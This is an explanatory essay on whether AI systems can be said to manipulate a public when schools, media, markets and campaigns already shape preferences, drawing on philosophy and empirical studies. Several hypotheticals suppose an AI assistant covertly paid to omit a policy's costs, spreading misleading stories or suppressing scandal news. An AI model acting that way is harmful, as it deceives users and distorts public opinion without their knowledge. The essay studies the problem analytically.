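# Endogenous Preferences and the Baseline Problem for Claims of Collective Manipulation

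## What is the baseline problem for claims of collective manipulation?

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Preferences include tastes, such as liking tea more than coffee, and political and moral attitudes, such as favouring a carbon tax. A preference is endogenous when it has been partly shaped by the institutions, choices or messages that people use it to judge. For example, if schools teach people what to value and a government later asks those people whether they approve of the schools, any approval is partly a result of that teaching.

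Manipulation is influence that is wrongful, or at least suspect, because of how it works on the person. Collective manipulation shifts the preferences of a whole public or a large part of it. Anyone who accuses an AI system of this needs a baseline, meaning a state or standard with which to compare people's current preferences. Schools, newspapers, advertisers and political parties had already shaped what people wanted before the AI system came along. The baseline problem is that it is not clear why those earlier preferences, the obvious choice of baseline, should count as the true ones.

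### Preferences, influence and manipulation

Economists long avoided the difficulty by treating preferences as given. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, traces the habit to Thomas Hobbes, who asked readers to imagine men springing out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to each other. If people came into the world like that, an economist could treat their wants as fixed and ask how well a market or a law satisfies them. Bowles objects that markets and laws also change wants. An economist who ignores this will predict a policy's effects badly and cannot coherently evaluate the policy, because it changes the wants used to judge it.

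Bowles defines preferences broadly, as reasons for behaviour that, together with a person's beliefs and abilities, account for what the person does in a given situation. This definition includes values, habits and addictions as well as tastes. He also distinguishes a change in preferences from a change in behaviour alone. A driver who slows down for speed cameras has responded to an incentive. If the same driver later slows down on roads without cameras, their preference has probably changed, because it now affects their behaviour outside the setting that produced it.

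AI researchers have inherited the older habit of treating preferences as fixed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that common methods for training AI systems on human feedback assume that a single reward function can represent what a person wants. These methods treat preferences as static and asocial, so it is unclear what serving a person's preferences means once they change. This problem matters more when the system talks with the people it is supposed to serve.

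Influence is a neutral word for anything that affects what people think, want or do. Manipulation is harder to define. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes it from coercion and rational persuasion, and sorts most definitions into three families: influence that bypasses or undermines reason, trickery, and pressure. Each family has trouble with familiar cases. For example, many people consider nagging manipulative, though it involves no trick. The entry also separates the question of which influences are manipulative from that of when and why manipulation is wrong. AI researchers have not settled these questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the line between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious.

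Some definitions contain an implicit baseline. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a means of getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of chatbots, describes the manipulated party as someone tricked into doing what they otherwise would not do. These baselines can give different results. Suppose a voter opposes a policy in January and would have come to support it by June just from reading the newspaper, but an AI assistant wins her over in March with a misleading story. Her support in June fits the first description, because she was not initially inclined to support the policy, but not the second, because she would have supported it by then anyway.

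### The argument in premises

The baseline problem can be put as an argument against every claim of collective manipulation:

1. If someone has manipulated a public, that public has distorted preferences.
2. A distorted preference is one that has departed from an undistorted preference.
3. Social influences form all preferences.
4. Therefore no undistorted preferences exist for the public's preferences to have departed from, and no one has manipulated the public.

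The argument's conclusion follows only if a preference is distorted simply because social influences formed it. This premise is missing from the argument, and most people who find the argument persuasive assume it without noticing.

Social influences do not form all preferences, but this does little to solve the baseline problem. Bowles quotes psychologists who say that people are born disliking pain and bitter tastes and liking sweetness, but acquire almost all their other likes and dislikes. A baseline made up only of innate preferences would exclude views on carbon taxes and most of the other preferences that people accuse AI systems of distorting.

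The unstated step from "socially formed" to "distorted" is a better target. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, grants that presumably none of our preferences are fully self-created, but holds that some are still autonomous because they belong to a life that people govern by their own commitments. This view requires a way to distinguish good causal histories from bad ones. Theories of adaptive preferences, which people form because one option is available and the alternative is not, offer one, as does Enoch's own theory about injustice. Ordinary practice also supports this approach. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that public health bodies deliberately try to change people's wish to smoke, and regard this as legitimate because misinformation and addiction helped to create the wish. Cigarette advertising and anti-smoking campaigns are both social influences,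 so anyone who thinks that only one of them corrupts what people want has already rejected the step.

One can also question whether distortion must be a departure from an undistorted preference that actually exists. A builder can call a wall crooked without owning a perfectly straight one. Similarly, a critic can compare the public's present preferences with those it would have had under some other influence, or with its enlightened preferences, meaning what its members would prefer with full information and adequate deliberation. Nobody needs to have held these preferences. This critic must instead explain why the hypothetical public should have authority over the real one.

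Finally, manipulation may not require distorted preferences. A doctor who uses invented statistics to frighten a patient into accepting a vaccine has manipulated him, even if the patient had excellent reasons to want the vaccine and his resulting preference is sensible. On this view, the fault lies in the process of influence. A related approach is to consider all the influences on a public and ask whether rival ones had a fair chance to compete. Neither approach needs a public will free of influence as its baseline, but the first needs a standard for a faulty process and the second needs one for fair competition.

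Accepting this conclusion would have consequences well beyond AI. It would mean that a state that controlled every newspaper and classroom for fifty years could not have manipulated its citizens. But the state's defenders could no longer cite public support as proof that citizens had freely endorsed the regime, because if no preference is undistorted, there is no distinction between free and manufactured public opinion for anyone to appeal to.

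Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same premises and call all influence manipulation. This is no better, because the word then cannot single out the influence that deserves criticism. If a chemistry lesson and a campaign of forged videos are both manipulation, a critic of the videos has to explain what is wrong with them in other terms. The same problem arises in a debate about coercion. In 1923 the American law professor Robert Hale argued that markets are coercive because the state enforces the owner's right to exclude others from property. Zwolinski (2026) replies in *Are Markets Coercive?* that the state also enforces people's rights over their own bodies, so by Hale's reasoning a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it.

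The fact that influence is unavoidable does not make every deliberate influence acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who cannot help bumping into other passengers. He still may not shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes to make the rival late for the interview. Likewise, an AI company cannot build an assistant that has no effect on its users' opinions, but this does not entitle it to choose whatever effects it likes and produce them by any means.

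### Nozick's two baselines

Philosophers met a similar problem when they tried to define coercion. Most think that threats coerce and offers do not, but in both cases the speaker will do something if and only if the listener does something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* gives the example of "Your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Telling a threat from an offer requires comparing what happens to people who refuse with how things would have gone without the proposal. A passer-by who refuses the robber ends up hurt, which is worse than a normal walk home, so the robber's proposal is a threat. A customer who turns down a travel agent gets no holiday, but people don't normally get holidays for free, so the customer is no worse off than normal and the agent's proposal is an offer.

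The American philosopher Robert Nozick set out this approach in his 1969 essay "Coercion", where he described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". He saw that the phrase is ambiguous. It can refer to what would normally happen, as when people expect a train to be late because of past experience, or to what morally should happen, as when they expect the railway to keep its promises. The first is a predictive baseline and the second is a moral one. Either can be used in the robber's case, with the same result.

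The predictive and moral baselines classify Nozick's slave case differently. An owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave has done. One day he promises to skip the next morning's beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task. Against the predictive baseline this is an offer, because the slave would otherwise have been beaten and now has a way to avoid it. Against the moral baseline it is a threat, because the owner should not be beating him at all. Kiener adds in *Coercion* that the owner should not own him in the first place. Most readers feel sure that a slave who performs the task is coerced, and only the moral baseline supports that judgment.

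The same distinction applies to preferences. A counterfactual baseline is what people would have preferred had a given influence been absent or different. It corresponds to Nozick's predictive baseline, and researchers can try to estimate it with experiments and surveys. A moralised baseline compares the influence with how people ought to have been treated, whether or not anyone would in fact have treated them that way. (Enoch's account of unjust histories borrows from Nozick here.)

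The slave case shows the weakness of relying on counterfactuals alone. A long history of abuse lowers the baseline, so that slightly milder abuse looks like a favour. If a public has lived with state propaganda for decades, an AI assistant that lies to people half as often improves on what they would normally hear, so a counterfactual comparison counts in its favour even though it still lies. The influencer may also have lowered the baseline on purpose. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined an employer who prevents anyone on an island from building a boat to leave, then offers starvation wages to a destitute person there. Zimmerman thought that the right comparison was with the person's situation had the employer not interfered. By the same reasoning, a company that had driven the local newspapers out of business could not fairly defend its assistant by pointing out that users would otherwise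 have no news.

Moralised baselines require a judgement about what people are owed before anyone can tell whether they face a threat. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion is the standard defence of such baselines, held that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, which he often understood as a question of rights. Kiener reports the complaint that such views are circular, and that they have trouble with a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot", which looks coercive but is legitimate. If "manipulated" means "influenced in a way that people ought not to be", a critic cannot first establish that an AI system manipulated the public and then conclude from this that it acted wrongly. The critic must first judge what the public was owed, and people will disagree about that.

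When the two baselines diverge, Nozick's rule is to use the one that the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the moral baseline applies. Critics objected to this rule even for coercion, because people's wishes seem a poor guide to what counts as normal. Most customers would prefer free electricity, but it would be odd to make that the baseline and conclude that the power company threatens them when it mentions cutting off those who do not pay.

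The rule is harder to apply to manipulation than to coercion, because coercion changes a person's options but normally not how they rank them. The slave hates beatings both before and after the proposal, so we can consult a stable preference. An AI assistant that changes users' preferences may also change which baseline they prefer. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) imagines a system that also changes its users' views on what counts as manipulation, and argues that designers and regulators should not rewrite their whole theory of manipulation to match. If the public denies having been manipulated, it may be right, but its denial is not enough to establish that.

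### A worked example

Suppose 40% of a country's public supports a policy before an AI assistant spreads there, and 52% supports it afterwards. Suppose also, unrealistically, that researchers know what support would have been in three other situations: if people had kept using only older media, if a rival company's assistant had spread instead, and if the whole public had gone through something like a deliberative poll. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing, group discussion and questions to experts.

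| Baseline | Support at baseline | Shift, given actual support of 52% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant spread | 40% | +12 points |
| Older media alone | 47% | +5 points |
| A rival assistant | 55% | −3 points |
| After a deliberative poll | 60% | −8 points |

Support would have risen by seven points under older media anyway, perhaps because of events that had nothing to do with AI. The +5 is therefore a better estimate than the +12 of the difference the assistant made, provided that older media are the right comparison. If the rival assistant would otherwise have taken over the market, then the actual assistant kept support three points lower than it would have been. Depending on the baseline, the same 52% can be used as evidence that the company raised support for the policy or that it reduced it.

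The −8 looks different, because a deliberative poll arguably shows what people think after proper consideration. Even so, it does not show that the assistant manipulated the public. Under older media, support would have fallen 13 points short of the deliberative figure, so the assistant brought the public closer to it. The remaining gap could be due to deception, or to most people not having time to read briefing papers.

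All four numbers are also compatible with quite different conduct by the company. The assistant might set out the evidence for and against the policy whenever someone asks, leading some users to change their minds. Or supporters of the policy might have secretly paid the company, and the assistant might leave out the policy's costs. Either could produce 52%. The same net change can also result from different individual changes. A rise of 12 points might mean that 12% of the public came to support the policy and nobody abandoned it, or that 30% came to support it while 18% gave it up. Even a shift of zero would not rule out manipulation, because the assistant might have suppressed news of a scandal that would have turned people against the policy.

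The table does not include a moralised baseline, and a survey alone could not supply one. Someone first has to decide what the company owed its users, such as answers that no hidden sponsor had paid for. Researchers could then try to estimate support under an assistant that met that standard and subtract the result from 52%. The difference would measure how much the hidden payment changed public opinion. Whether the company wronged its users by taking the money does not depend on the size of that difference.

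## How far do schools, media, markets and campaigns already shape what people want?

The baseline problem depends on ordinary institutions shaping people's preferences. Hardly anyone would deny outright that they do, but the size of the effect matters. If schools, broadcasters and parties had little effect on what people want, a public's preferences before AI assistants arrived would be easier to defend as a baseline.

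The effect is hard to measure because people choose many of their influences. Viewers of a conservative news channel vote for conservative parties more often than other people do, but many of them would have voted that way without the channel. Researchers therefore look for cases in which exposure depended on something other than people's views, such as the order of channels on a cable box.

An influence can change a belief (how common someone thinks bribery is), a preference (how much redistribution they want) or a behaviour (how they vote). A voter who learns that a candidate lied about her record may switch parties while still wanting the same policies, so a changed vote is weak evidence of a changed preference.

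### Schools

Some of the best evidence on schools comes from China. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced a new high school politics curriculum, province by province, with the stated aim of shaping students' political views. In each province, the last students to enter high school before the change used the old textbooks throughout, and those who entered a year later used the new ones. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces, some of whom had used the old textbooks and some the new.

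The researchers estimate the textbooks' effect by comparing how much trust in officials changes from one year group to the next in provinces that did and did not switch textbooks. Suppose trust rises by six points between the last year group to use the old textbooks and the first to use the new ones, but by only one point between the same year groups in a province that did not switch. National news or the students' ages could explain the one point, so the researchers attribute only the other five to the textbooks. Provinces did not switch in random order, and richer ones tended to go first. But any other cause of the five-point difference must have affected one year group in a province without affecting the group just ahead of it.

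Students who used the new textbooks trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and saw China as more democratic. They were also more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets. These shifts were around 10–20% of a standard deviation. A shift of 20% of a standard deviation would move a student from the middle of the old-textbook group to about its 58th percentile. Cantoni and colleagues calculated persuasion rates, the share of students who adopted a view because of the new curriculum, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate was 8%, and more than a quarter of the outcomes had rates above 20%.

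The government did not achieve all its aims. It hoped that students would identify more with a nation that united China's ethnic groups, but the survey found no statistically significant change. It also hoped that they would care more about the environment, but if anything they came to care less, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. Attempts to shape people can also backfire, and Cantoni and colleagues cite evidence that this happened when the United States tried to assimilate German Americans in the early twentieth century.

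Only 18.6% of the students invited to the online survey replied. A team later took paper questionnaires to the dormitories of students who had not replied, and 78% of those they approached filled one in. Among these students, the effects had the same direction as in the online survey on 8 of 12 measures. Peking University students are also unusual. They learn textbooks exceptionally well, which could make the effect larger than elsewhere, but they have a reputation for liberal and critical views, which could make it smaller.

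Another possibility is that the textbooks taught students which opinions to express without changing their private views. There is some reason to doubt this, because many students were willing to report limited trust in officials: 65% rated their trust in local government at three or lower on a five-point scale.

Several of the changes were in beliefs about partly factual questions, such as how common bribery is and how democratic China is. The new textbooks contained new facts, and the word "election" appeared 120 times in them, compared with twice in the old ones. Scepticism about free markets is closer to a preference, but the survey had only one question about it. Students who used the new textbooks were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, but their political participation did not change significantly.

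Later work on the same reform did find a change in political behaviour. *Curriculum, Political Participation, and Career Choice* (Li, Luo and Wang, 2025) used a nationally representative survey of college students and found that the new curriculum raised the likelihood of joining the Chinese Communist Party by 14% and of getting a state-sector job after graduation by 15%. Party membership can help a career in China, so some students may have joined out of ambition rather than because they had come to admire the party.

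### Political systems

Germany's division after the Second World War seemed to offer a test of how a whole political system, and not only its school curriculum, shapes what people want, because people who had shared a country lived under communism on one side of a border and capitalism on the other. *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compared the two populations after reunification in 1990. East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, especially in the older cohorts, which had lived under communism for longer. The gap was narrowing, but the paper estimated that it would take one to two generations to close.

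Part of this gap can be explained without any change in underlying preferences. About a third of it arose because the East had become poorer than the West and so gained from redistribution, according to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), a summary of an earlier version of the study. East Germans were also more likely to think that social conditions, not individual effort, determine how people's lives turn out. This belief gives them a reason to support redistribution even if they have the same values as West Germans who do not support it.

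The comparison also has a more basic weakness, because the two populations differed before communism. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, note that the border followed old state and provincial boundaries. In the December 1924 election, left-wing parties won 40.6% of the vote in the counties that later became East Germany and 25.4% in those that became West Germany. About a fifth of the East's population then moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and people who disliked communism were probably more likely to leave. Some of the gap in 1990 would therefore have existed even if both sides had lived under the same system.

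Becker and colleagues still conclude that communism had lasting effects on political preferences, relying more on the narrowing of the gap than on the gap itself. Old voting patterns could explain why East and West disagreed in 1990, but not why they disagreed less afterwards, though Westerners moving east could account for some of the narrowing. Comparisons within East Germany avoid much of the problem, and they suggest that life under a system can also turn people against it. Near the border with the West, the regime had forcibly moved whole villages and subjected people to frequent checks. After reunification, the communist party's successor won a smaller share of the vote there than elsewhere in the East, although the communists had if anything done better in the border area before the war.

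East Germany's influence on people's preferences has outlasted the state. Twenty-seven years after reunification, East Germans still favoured redistribution more strongly than West Germans, and convergence had slowed. Evidence from people born after reunification suggests that parents had passed on their preferences. Early attachments seem to matter within the East too. *How Did GDR Socialization in Adolescence Shape Political Attitudes* (2025) finds that young people in Saxony who identified more strongly with the East German state in 1987 were more sympathetic to socialism over thirty years later, but no less likely to approve of unification. Their families may also have differed, so this result cannot be attributed entirely to the state's schools and youth organisations.

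### Television and radio

Entertainment can change major life decisions without anyone arguing for the change. Brazilian soap operas, almost all produced by the Globo network, portrayed families much smaller than real ones. Globo reached different parts of the country at different times, which let La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, compare areas with and without its signal. Using census data from 1970 to 1991, they found that women in areas with Globo had significantly fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women were deciding to stop having children sooner.

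Comparisons like this would mislead if Globo had expanded first into places where birth rates were already falling, but La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that this explained the result. The names parents gave their children and the content of the programmes also suggest that the soap operas, and not just television in general, had an effect. But the main outcome is a behaviour, so it doesn't show whether preferences changed. Some women may have come to want smaller families, while others may have wanted them all along and learned from the programmes that small families were socially acceptable.

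Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies added the conservative channel Fox News in 20% of American towns. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) argue that which towns got the channel was largely a matter of chance, once one controls for differences between them. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where Fox News had arrived. They estimate that the channel convinced 3–8% of its viewers to vote Republican. The effect on a whole town was smaller because many residents did not watch it.

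A later study, *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017), used a different source of chance variation: a channel's position in the line-up, which affects how much people watch it. Positions did not correlate with the demographic traits that predict viewing and voting, or with viewing among local satellite subscribers. Among viewers who watched an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week because of its position, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points. This estimate concerns a small change in viewing, so it does not imply that an extra 25 minutes would raise the share by three points. More viewing may have little further effect on people who already watch for hours.

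Martin and Yurukoglu estimated larger changes using a model in which viewers choose news that suits their views, and the news then changes those views. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that removing a cable news channel in the model swung vote shares by up to 6–7% in later years. He also said that polarisation had risen fairly modestly among the public, and much less than in Congress. Martin told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the Fox News effect had grown since the early 2000s, probably because the channel had gained viewers and become more conservative.

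Vote shares do not measure what changed in viewers' minds. DellaVigna and Kaplan suggest two possibilities. Viewers might learn something from the channel but later discount it as they recognise the channel's bias, so the effect would be temporary. Or the channel might persuade them whether or not it gives them good reasons, and the effect could be permanent. In either case, voters could still want the same things from government as before.

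How persuasive a broadcast is also depends on its message. Cantoni and colleagues cite a study of an independent Russian television station that had a persuasion rate of 8% when it encouraged people to vote for opposition parties and 65% when it discouraged them from voting for the pro-government party. Another study they cite found that Serbian radio had a persuasion rate of 4–5% in Croatia.

### Markets

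Trade may change how people treat each other even when no one broadcasts a message. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran three behavioural experiments in 15 diverse populations. In such experiments, a player might divide money with an anonymous stranger, or pay to punish someone who divided it unfairly. The researchers measured market integration by the percentage of calories that people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. People in populations that bought more of their food behaved more fairly, and people in larger communities punished unfairness more.

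Dividing money with a stranger is not a market transaction, so by Bowles's test the difference in behaviour may well reflect a difference in preferences. But nobody assigned markets to some populations and not others. Communities that already treated strangers fairly may have found it easier to start trading with them. People who often handle money with strangers may also apply a familiar rule in the experiment without caring more about fairness. The result fits the view that markets form preferences but is weaker causal evidence than the Chinese textbook study.

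The German case also bears on markets. Becker and colleagues describe solidarity experiments that another group ran in 1995 and 2009 with students in Magdeburg, in the east, and Essen, in the west. East German students were less fair and less willing to cooperate both times, and the gap showed no sign of closing. This is what one would expect if markets encourage fairness towards strangers, though East Germany differed from the West in many other ways. West German students in the East behaved somewhat like their East German classmates. They may have adapted to local norms, or people who already fitted those norms may have been more willing to move there.

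What people learned from communism also depended on how they had been treated under it, as their later investments show. In the 2000s, East Germans still put less money into the stock market than West Germans did. The difference seems to have been larger among people who had lived in communist "showcase cities", while East Germans who had suffered heavy pollution or religious repression invested more.

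### Election campaigns

Campaigns are the easiest of these influences to study, because a campaign can choose at random which voters to contact and then compare them with the rest. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such field experiments and found an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose. They then ran nine more experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

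Timing explains some of the apparent successes. Contact a few months before an election can change people's survey answers, but the effect wears off by Election Day, according to a Mother Jones account of the research. Some voters may also be open to persuasion even when the average effect is zero. Working America, a political organisation, ran early experiments to find which voters responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on similar people. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition, according to Kalla and Broockman.

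These experiments measure the effect of additional contact, not of the whole campaign. Voters who weren't canvassed still saw the news, heard the candidates and talked to their friends. A party that stopped campaigning altogether might lose many votes, and comparing voters within a campaign cannot detect this. General elections are also a hard test of persuasion, because many voters already choose by the party label on the ballot. And because a vote is a behaviour, it can stay the same when an opinion changes. A canvasser might convince someone that a candidate's tax plan is bad without stopping them from voting for the candidate's party.

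### Lasting and fleeting influence

The table compares how long people were under each influence with what researchers measured.

| Influence | Typical exposure | Main outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese politics textbooks | Three years of school | Beliefs, preferences, some behaviour | Several attitudes moved by 10–20% of a standard deviation |
| East German communism | Up to 45 years | Beliefs and preferences | A gap lasting decades, part of which predates communism |
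| Brazilian soap operas | Years of broadcasts | Behaviour | Significantly fewer children |
| Fox News | Up to four years by 2000 | Behaviour | Republican vote up by 0.4–0.7 points |
| Market integration | Everyday life | Behaviour in experiments | Fairer treatment of others |
| Campaign contact | Brief contact | Behaviour | Average effect of zero |

Long, early or immersive exposure can have lasting effects, while brief contact with a campaign often does little. Cantoni and colleagues think it plausible that schools persuade more than the media because students spend so much time on the material and young people's views are easier to change. But these cases also differ in other ways. Chinese students had to learn the official textbook to pass their exams, whereas voters can turn a canvasser away and hear from the other party soon afterwards. Adults in a general election have also often supported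 the same party for years, while a teenager may be thinking about market regulation for the first time.

A voter may ignore canvassers because her parents, school and neighbours gave her a firm party loyalty long ago. Preferences that are hard to change may therefore be as endogenous as those that change easily.

Preferences can be endogenous without being infinitely malleable. The East German state controlled schools and most of the economy for decades, yet support for state intervention began to move towards the West German level after reunification. The Chinese government controlled the content of its textbooks, but still did not make students keener on protecting the environment. An accusation that an AI company changed public opinion therefore needs more evidence than the company's intent and its ability to reach everyone.

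Each study, however, estimates a counterfactual baseline for one influence and leaves the others in place, so modest effects do not mean that most of what people want was there before society influenced them. The Chinese students in the comparison group had studied the government's previous politics curriculum. Comparing two politics textbooks can detect the effect of the passages that differ, but not of anything that both teach. Similarly, the towns without Fox News had other news.

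## When influence changes what people want, should the old wants or the new ones judge it?

A soap opera that leads women to want smaller families also changes the wants by which they would judge it. Anyone who asks whether the influence was good for the women has to judge it by either what they wanted before or what they want now.

### Wants that production creates

Rich countries often justify producing more goods by pointing out that people want them. *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1958), objects that production itself creates many of these wants. This can happen passively, as when someone sees a neighbour's new car and comes to want one, or deliberately, through advertising. Galbraith called this the dependence effect because wants come to depend on the output that satisfies them. He argued that satisfying such wants cannot justify the production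 that created them.

Galbraith accepted that a want can be worth satisfying even if its origin is odd. He imagined a man whom demons visit every morning, filling him with a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for chamber pots. It would make sense to find the man his shirts. But if he had bred the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might do better with fewer demons than with more shirts. Galbraith concluded that economists cannot assume people are better off at a higher level of production, since they may have more wants to satisfy as well as more goods. He also made the stronger claim that wants which advertising can create are not very urgent, since a hungry man does not need an advertisement to tell him to eat.

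In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1961) accepted that society produces nearly all wants beyond food, shelter and sex, but denied that this makes them unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before anyone had written one, and schools deliberately teach children to like them. Hayek argued that by Galbraith's reasoning, literature, music and painting would be worthless.

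Hayek is right about this, but one of Galbraith's examples supports a narrower argument that Hayek's reply does not refute. Galbraith described a humanitarian who collects money for more hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking people over with his car to keep the beds full. The injured need those beds as urgently as any other patients, but the doctor cannot claim credit for treating injuries he caused. Similarly, an advertised want may matter a great deal to the person who has it, even if the company that created the want has done that person no favour by satisfying it.

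Sometimes, though, creating a want and then satisfying it is a favour. A teacher who gets a pupil to love Jane Austen and lends her the novels has probably left her better off. To tell the teacher from the doctor, one has to compare the person before the want existed with the same person after it is satisfied. This is easy in the doctor's case, because his patients never wanted to be run over and still don't. But the pupil may have thought at the start that reading Austen was a waste of time.

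Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He denied that any producer could, because each competes with all the others and consumers learn from each other's example. This part of his reply therefore depends on how markets happen to work, and it would be weaker wherever one influence dominated the rest.

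### One change, two verdicts

Suppose people in a village spend their evenings dancing until a television mast goes up, and after a few years most of them stay home and watch television. Before the mast, they would have rated dancing at 10 and television at 6. Now they rate dancing at 4 and television at 9.

| | Dancing | Television | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the old wants | 10 | 6 | Loss of 4 |
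| By the new wants | 4 | 9 | Gain of 5 |

Nothing in the villagers' preferences guarantees that a point on the old scale is worth the same as a point on the new one, so comparing or adding ratings across the two scales cannot settle the matter. Comparing the 10 that the villagers gave their old life with the 9 they give their new one makes television a loss of 1. But if we double the new ratings, to 8 and 18, they describe the same preference for television over dancing, and the loss of 1 becomes a gain of 8. Similarly, adding the loss of 4 on the old scale to the gain of 5 on the new one gives a gain of 1, but doubling the old ratings turns this into a loss of 3.

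Economists have applied this reasoning to advertising. In *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Goddard (1996) explains that if a campaign changes people's utility functions (which assign a number to each option), demand before and after the campaign comes from different functions. An economist therefore cannot measure the change in welfare by comparing the two demand curves.

Sometimes nobody needs to choose between the old wants and the new ones. Suppose the villagers had kept their dances and watched television only on wet nights. By their old wants they might have rated this at 12, up from 10, and by their new wants at 9, up from 4. Scores on one scale still can't be compared with scores on the other, but the change is an improvement on both.

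### Advertising judged by tastes before and after

Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman looked for this kind of agreement in a model of advertising. In *Advertising and Welfare* (1976), a working paper that became a journal article in 1978, they asked whether a campaign was worth its cost, holding tastes fixed either as they were before the campaign or as they were after it. They found that in a wide range of plausible circumstances companies advertise too much, even by the tastes that the advertising created and even when the companies' profits count as a benefit.

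An invented example shows how this can happen. A monopolist sells 100 units at £10 each, and each unit costs £6 to make. A campaign costing £30 then lets it sell 105 units at £10.20. Its profit rises from £400 to £411, so the campaign is worth running. Suppose buyers value the five extra units at an average of £9.90 each by their old tastes and £10.30 by their new ones. After production costs, the extra units produce a benefit of £19.50 by the old tastes or £21.50 by the new ones, both less than the £30 cost of the campaign.

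The company still makes money because it charges 20p more for each of the 100 units that it would have sold anyway. That £20 is a gain to the company and an equal loss to its customers, so it adds nothing to the total. For small campaigns the general rule is:

Change in total welfare = change in profit − (units sold × rise in price)

A company keeps advertising until a little more would add nothing to its profit. If advertising raises the price, the last part of the campaign reduces total welfare. Economists can therefore criticise some advertising without deciding which tastes are the true ones, and the criticism holds even if customers now love the product.

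The result depends on who ends up with the goods. In a comment on the article, Shapiro (1980) showed that the analysis fails with more than one consumer, because it assumes that the people who bought the product before the campaign would be the ones who valued it most afterwards. Suppose the campaign in the example moved ten units from people who now value them at £10 each to people who now value them at £11 each. By the new tastes this is a gain of £10, which outweighs the campaign's loss of £8.50. By the old tastes it may be no gain, so judging by the old tastes and judging by the new ones no longer lead to the same conclusion.

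Franklin Fisher and John McGowan made a different criticism in 1979, that holding tastes fixed leaves out any extra satisfaction that comes from having the new tastes, as when a campaign makes people enjoy a drink they used to find dull. This is a real omission, but an economist could correct it only with the common scale that the village example lacks.

Other economists have denied that tastes change in the way this problem requires. In their 1977 article *De Gustibus*, Stigler and Becker proposed explaining apparent changes of taste by changes in prices, knowledge and skill. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it, so she enjoys each concert more even though her underlying tastes stay the same. Becker and Kevin Murphy later treated advertisements as goods that make other goods more enjoyable, in a paper that Bagwell reprinted in *The Economics of Advertising*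 alongside the exchange over Dixit and Norman's article. If one stable set of tastes lay behind all four of the villagers' ratings, comparing 10 with 9 would make sense after all, and television would have left them one point worse off.

But behaviour alone cannot show which stable tastes those are. An economist could say that the villagers had become better at enjoying television or that they had lost the skill of enjoying dances. Both descriptions would fit their choices, but they imply different effects on the villagers' welfare. The approach also suits music better than politics, because a voter who used to favour a carbon tax and now opposes it has not obviously become more or less skilled at anything.

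### What each yardstick rewards

Education makes it hard to insist that we judge influence by the old wants. The American economist Herbert Gintis took up the problem in a 1974 paper on welfare criteria with endogenous preferences, with schooling as his main case. A school helps pupils get what they already want, but it also affects what they will want as adults. If a 10-year-old would rather play football than learn to read music, that preference would count against her music lessons even if she later became a happy violinist.

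Judging by the old wants also favors earlier influence over later influence, simply because it came first. Suppose a government has taught a generation that women should not work outside the home, and a foreign radio station then persuades many people in that generation otherwise. Judged by the wants the government instilled, the broadcasts made things worse.

Judging by new wants has the opposite fault, because the more thoroughly an influence converts people, the better it looks. Gintis and Samuel Bowles argued in a later book, *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976), that American schools prepared children for hierarchical workplaces by rewarding obedience and punctuality. If they were right, a survey of graduates' job satisfaction would partly measure how well the schools had prepared them for such workplaces. A school that tried to produce obedient workers and failed would score worse,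 because its graduates would resent their bosses.

Requiring the old and new wants to agree avoids rewarding either the earlier influence or the later one, but it leaves many cases undecided, including the village's switch from dancing to television. These are often the cases that matter most, since people seldom complain of manipulation when everyone's past and present wants favour the result. And if the rule is to leave things as they are when the wants disagree, it again rewards earlier influences.

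### AI systems that can change the reward function

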